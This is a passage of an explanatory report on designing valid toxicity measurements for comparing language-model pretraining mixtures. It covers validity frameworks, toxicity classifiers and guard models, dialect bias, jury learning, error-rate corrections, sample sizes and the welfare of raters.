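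## What would a sound measurement for comparing mixtures need?

Judges that make the same errors can all agree on a wrong ranking, so researchers need other ways to check that a score measures toxicity. Social scientists have the same problem with ideas such as democracy and social class, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides the measurement of such ideas into four levels, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to systems that generate text. The table applies it to toxicity.

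| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Rudeness, hate, threats, swearing, bullying |
| Systematized concept, or construct | One explicit definition | Text that insults, threatens or demeans a person or group, except where it quotes such language to report or oppose it |
| Instrument | The procedure that produces numbers | Guidelines, raters, a classifier, a threshold and a rule for combining scores |
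| Measurements | The numbers | 12.5% of model A's outputs flagged |

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often appear to jump from the first level to the third. A team does this when it asks crowdworkers whether a text is "toxic" without defining the word, leaving each worker to supply a definition.

Wallach and colleagues sketch an alternative measure for text that demeans social groups. Researchers first choose the groups, such as women and people with disabilities. They then list the patterns that make a text demeaning, such as comparing the group to an animal, an object or a disease, and count those patterns in each output. People can dispute this definition before anyone builds a classifier. Someone with a disability might object, for example, that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

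Separating the levels shows which disagreements more data could settle. Two developers who disagree about whether friendly swearing is toxic have different constructs, and more labels cannot settle which of them is right. If they agree that it is harmless but their classifier flags it, the error is in the instrument, and a labelled sample will reveal it. Adcock and Collier advise researchers to defend a definition by the purpose of the study, not by claiming to know what the concept "really" means. A developer could reasonably count all swearing as toxic for a children's tutor but not for a moderation tool.

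### Testing the instrument

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) separates reliability, whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from validity, whether the result means what researchers take it to mean. The third column lists possible ways to apply the paper's checks to a comparison of two mixtures.

| Check | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the same text get the same score later? | Rescore a fixed set of outputs at the start and end of the study |
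| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Read the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs of each model |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole definition and nothing else? | Include coded insults, quoted abuse and friendly swearing |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with a validated measure of the same construct? | Compare the scores with trained raters' judgements |
| Discriminant validity | Does it track something else? | Compare the scores with counts of swearwords, identity words and dialect features |
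| Predictive validity | Does it predict related events outside the definition? | See whether users report high-scoring answers |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it reproduce what researchers already know? | Confirm that a model fine-tuned on abusive posts scores higher |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Find out whose text a filter based on it would delete |

Detoxification papers mostly rely on the convergent check, comparing one classifier with another. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has validated gives a false sense of security. Their example is the scores American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Two scores that both use arrests as a record of crimes will tend to agree, even though the police arrest some innocent people and miss some crimes. Perspective and Detoxify have a similar problem, since both were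 trained on Jigsaw's labels.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same checks to language models used as judges. An instrument that is valid in one context may not be valid in another. A model trained on a new mixture may write in a new style, so researchers need to repeat at least the content and discriminant checks on its outputs.

### Ten requirements for a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues drew up ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective. The first five are technical, and the other five concern how people run the tool.

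| Requirement | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind every result, and give each version a permanent label |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Accept information about who is speaking, to whom and in reply to what, and report when it is missing |
| Uncertainty | Make the score show how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
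| Multilinguality | Test every language and report each one separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any one vendor and separate from whatever it evaluates |
| Transparency | Let outsiders inspect the model, its training data and the annotators' instructions |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities, and keep their disagreements on record |
| Accountability | Let independent auditors check the tool continuously, and publish their findings and the changes made in response |
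| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service |

No single research team can arrange all of this, but some of it already exists elsewhere. For example, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, gives every task a version number, and contributors increase it whenever they make a change that would affect comparisons.

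The required context is easier to provide when grading a model's outputs than when filtering its training data. A researcher can show the judge the prompt that led to each output, but a crawled page often has no record of its audience.

### Today's tools

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. They ran no tests of their own, and some details have changed or need qualifying.

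Researchers can easily keep Detoxify fixed by storing a copy, but it is old. Unitary's *detoxify 0.5.2* (2024) dates the latest package to February 2024 and the multilingual model to October 2021. Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta* lists nine identity labels used for the version meant to reduce bias. The labels include Muslim, Black, and gay or lesbian, but not transgender or any dialect. On Detoxify's original model, Ghimire found that tweets in African American English had an average "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high as tweets in Standard American English.

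Researchers can repeat a measurement made with OpenAI's moderation service by using a dated version of the model, for as long as OpenAI keeps that version available. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists one, although Hartmann and colleagues criticise the service for offering only a name that points to the latest version. The model has not changed since September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Researchers who use the undated name should still expect changes, because OpenAI announces continuous upgrades in *Moderation* and warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibrating.

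None of the service's 13 fixed categories is rudeness, so a researcher studying toxicity would have to use harassment and hate. OpenAI measures accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The service reaches 0.95 for sexual content, 0.83 for harassment, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment, so it is weakest on one of the most serious kinds of abuse. To reduce bias, OpenAI trained an earlier version on pairs in which a sentence such as "[subject] is selfish" was labeled hateful when the subject was Latinos and safe when it was a black blanket. Such pairs teach a model that insulting an object is harmless, but they don't teach it that merely mentioning a group is harmless too.

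Open guard models are newer, and some let researchers write their own definition of toxicity. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists Nvidia's NemotronGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard (released in 2026) among those that do, but not Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or ShieldGemma. This partly contradicts Hartmann and colleagues, who say that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition from a policy in the prompt. Researchers should therefore test whether rewriting the policy changes a model's labels.

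Models also have difficulty following a written policy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds moderation systems, measured both kinds of error on English test sentences. The harmless sentences resemble hate speech, for instance by quoting it to oppose it, and the hateful ones contain no slurs or swearwords.

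| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Open toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The guard models did better than the classifier at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones, although their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot. PolyGuard was slightly better at this than the larger Qwen3Guard, but its threshold was so low that it flagged most of the harmless sentences. A study that reported only how many hateful sentences each model missed would make PolyGuard look almost perfect.

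General language models are also biased by dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, and 18 of them rated speakers of African American English as more toxic. The average gap was about half as large as the gap in how they rated the speakers' intelligence. Some models' gaps were not statistically significant, but errors in the same direction matter more here than random ones, because adding judges does not average them out.

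| Tool | Current version | Can researchers repeat a score later? | Who defines the construct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Package from 2024, multilingual model from 2021 | Yes, with a stored copy | Jigsaw |
| OpenAI's moderation service | September 2024 | While OpenAI offers the dated version | OpenAI |
| Open guard models | Mostly 2025 and 2026 | Yes, with a stored copy and the exact policy | The developer, or the user if the model allows it |
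| General language model as judge | New ones appear throughout the year | Yes if its weights are open, otherwise while the provider keeps it | Whoever writes the prompt |

An open guard model with a published policy is probably the best available choice for a single study. Researchers would still have to validate it on their own models' outputs, since the policy defines what the guard model should measure but does not show that the guard model follows that definition.

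### Keeping disagreement visible

A score validated against the majority view still does not show which annotators disagreed. Hartmann and colleagues want developers to record systematic disagreement, broken down by the annotators' identity and the group a text targets. One method is to train a model to predict how each annotator would label a text, so that it outputs a set of votes.

Gordon and colleagues built on this in 2022 with a method called jury learning. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, for instance six women and six men. The program draws annotators who match it, predicts each one's label and combines the predictions into a verdict. It repeats the draw many times so that the result does not depend on a single set of jurors.

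The make-up of the jury can determine whether it labels a comment toxic. Suppose that 30% of group X and 80% of group Y would call a comment toxic. A jury with nine members from X and three from Y casts an average of 5.1 of its 12 votes for "toxic", short of a majority. With three from X and nine from Y, the average is 8.1.

The main objection to jury learning is that someone must still choose the jury, and the method doesn't specify whether a small group targeted by a comment should have one seat or six. An ordinary majority vote also has a jury, made up of whoever took the annotation job, but jury learning at least makes the choice explicit, so other people can challenge it. In practice, predictions about individuals can also be poor, because demographic traits explain little of the difference between annotators. Before relying on a simulated jury, researchers should compare its votes with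 those of real group members whose labels the model has not seen.

A comparison of mixtures can show disagreement among raters without any simulation. Suppose raters from group X find 10% of model A's outputs toxic and 7% of model B's, while raters from group Y find 14% and 16%. The averages are 12% and 11.5%, so the two models look nearly equal, although group X would be better off with B and group Y with A.

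### Correcting a classifier with human labels

Human ratings can also correct a classifier's rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the observed rate $o$ gives the true share of harmful outputs:

$$h=\frac{o-f}{t-f}$$

To estimate the classifier's true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, people rate a random sample of the model's outputs without seeing the classifier's labels. If the classifier flags 12.5% of all outputs, and the sample gives $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, the corrected rate is (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05), or 10%.

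Correcting an estimate with error rates from another set of texts can make it worse. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares a language-model judge with human labels on one set of 7,838 texts and another of 900. The published figures imply that $t$ was about 0.92 on both sets, but that $f$ was 0.18 on the larger set and 0.09 on the smaller one. On the smaller set, the judge flagged 30% of the texts and people considered 26% hateful. Correcting the 30% with the error rates from the larger set gives 17%, which increases the error from 4 percentage points to 9.

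The errors also depended on which model had written the text. Most of the disagreements for OPT, an older model, were harmless texts that the judge called hateful, while GPT-4 had none of that kind. Each mixture therefore needs its own estimates of $t$ and $f$.

Each dialect also needs its own estimates of the classifier's error rates. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless text in standard English and 20% in African American English. If 2% of model A's harmless outputs and 20% of model B's are in African American English, the overall false positive rates are 5.3% for A and 8% for B. With $t = 0.8$, if 10% of each model's outputs are actually harmful, the classifier flags 12.8% of A's outputs and 15.2% of B's. Correcting both with the 5% false positive rate from standard English gives estimated harm rates of 10.4% for A and 13.6% for B, so B looks worse although the two are equally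 harmful.

Sabadin and colleagues calculate that when the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 test cases per dialect or language give an 80% chance of detecting one whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. They also warn against reporting the largest gap between groups without comparing it to the gap expected by chance. If ten groups have 100 cases each and all have a true error rate of 10%, the best and worst groups will still differ by 9.2 points on average. Researchers can find the gap expected by chance in their own data by shuffling the results between groups many times.

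The correction also adds uncertainty. If $f$ is estimated as 0.05 from 200 harmless outputs, the sampling error in $f$ alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by about 3.6 points in either direction, which is too much for comparing 10% with 8%. Using one estimate of $f$ for both models would cancel most of this error, but it would assume that the classifier errs equally often on both, which is what the sample is supposed to test.

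### A study of two mixtures

Researchers testing whether a developer should remove toxic pages from a pretraining corpus would first publish their definition of toxicity and the smallest difference that would change the decision, say 2 percentage points. They would then train models on the mixtures with and without those pages and on a third mixture as a control, using the same number of tokens for each.

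| Mixture | Toxic pages | Matched harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Kept | Kept |
| Filtered | Replaced | Kept |
| Control | Kept | Replaced |

The filtered models lose toxic pages, and the control models lose the same amount of harmless text, matched to the toxic pages by length, topic, kind of source, dialect and the groups mentioned. Ordinary web text replaces the removed pages in both cases. If filtering for toxicity matters, the two sets of models should differ. Comparing the filtered models only with models trained on the full data would not show whether a change came from losing toxicity or from losing, say, forum discussions about religion.

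A sound measurement would use one tool to select the toxic pages and different tools, preferably trained on different labels, to evaluate the models' outputs. People who know the relevant dialects would also read a sample of pages from both sides of the filter's threshold. Otherwise, an effect that researchers attribute to removing toxic text could partly come from removing a dialect.

The researchers test every model before and after identical post-training, because post-training reversed the ranking of the models in the 4chan experiment. The prompts include everyday requests, attempts to provoke abuse, and prompts written by speakers of African American English. The researchers plot the share of outputs that each automatic judge flags at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and check whether the ranking of the mixtures changes. They keep all the outputs so that others can rescore them.

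A sound comparison bases its main result on human ratings. Raters see each output with its prompt, in random order, without knowing which model wrote it. They judge toxicity and coherence separately. Some outputs appear twice, which shows how consistent each rater is.

For true rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the number of outputs to rate per mixture is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

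The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True rates | Outputs to rate per mixture |
|---|---|
| 10% and 2% | about 135 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 10% and 8% | about 3,200 |

A classifier with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$ would need about 7,200 outputs per mixture for the last comparison, because its errors shrink the gap from 2 percentage points to 1.5. Scoring more outputs takes little effort, but it helps only if $t$ and $f$ are the same for both mixtures.

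These numbers hold only if each mixture always produces the same model. Models trained on the same data from different random starting points also differ, and rating more outputs does not remove that variation. If the true rates of models trained on the same mixture have a standard deviation of 1 point, researchers need about four training runs per mixture to detect a difference of 2 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, they need about 16. They need a few more if they must estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. Most teams can afford this many runs only with small models, so a study of large models with one run per mixture can support claims about large differences but not about differences of 2 points.

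Finally, the researchers test whether filtering makes the model worse in other ways. They run standard capability tests and use matched harmless texts to check whether filtering widens the perplexity gap between African American English and standard English. A mixture is not clearly safer if it lowers toxicity by 2 points but makes the model much worse at predicting one group's ordinary writing.

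### Cost and the people who do the rating

With five raters per output, rating 3,200 outputs for each of three mixtures takes 48,000 judgements. At 30 seconds each, that is 400 hours of work, not counting training and breaks.

A classifier can reduce the number of ratings needed without determining the result. Suppose models trained on a mixture produce 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a classifier with the error rates above flags 1,250. People rate all the flagged outputs and a random 1,000 of the 8,750 others. They should find about 800 harmful outputs in the first group and 23 in the second. Each of the 23 stands for 8.75 outputs, so the estimated total is about 1,000, or 10%. This takes 2,250 ratings instead of 3,200 and is slightly more precise. Because people check both groups, the estimate remains correct even when the classifier's errors differ between mixtures, although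 a poor classifier makes it less precise.

The cheaper method exposes raters to more harmful text. They would read about 820 harmful outputs, more than a third of everything they see, compared with about 320 in a random sample of 3,200. Mixing flagged and unflagged outputs at least prevents any rater from spending a whole shift reading abuse.

Wallach and colleagues treat the effects on annotators as part of consequential validity. They mention low pay, lack of support for people who read distressing text, and burnout from burdensome training and too many pilot studies. Reducing that burden can conflict with other requirements of good measurement, since detailed guidelines take training and pilots to get right. People from targeted groups may also be the best at recognising coded insults, so relying on them for accuracy will expose them to the most abuse about themselves. Researchers could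 limit each person's share of harmful text, pay for breaks and let raters skip an output without losing pay.

Transparency also puts raters at risk. Hartmann and colleagues point out that publishing raters' demographic details increases the personal data held about people who may be least able to cope with a leak. A panel of five transgender raters from one city could be easy to identify. Publishing only group averages would protect them, but then other researchers could not use the data to predict individual votes or try a different jury.
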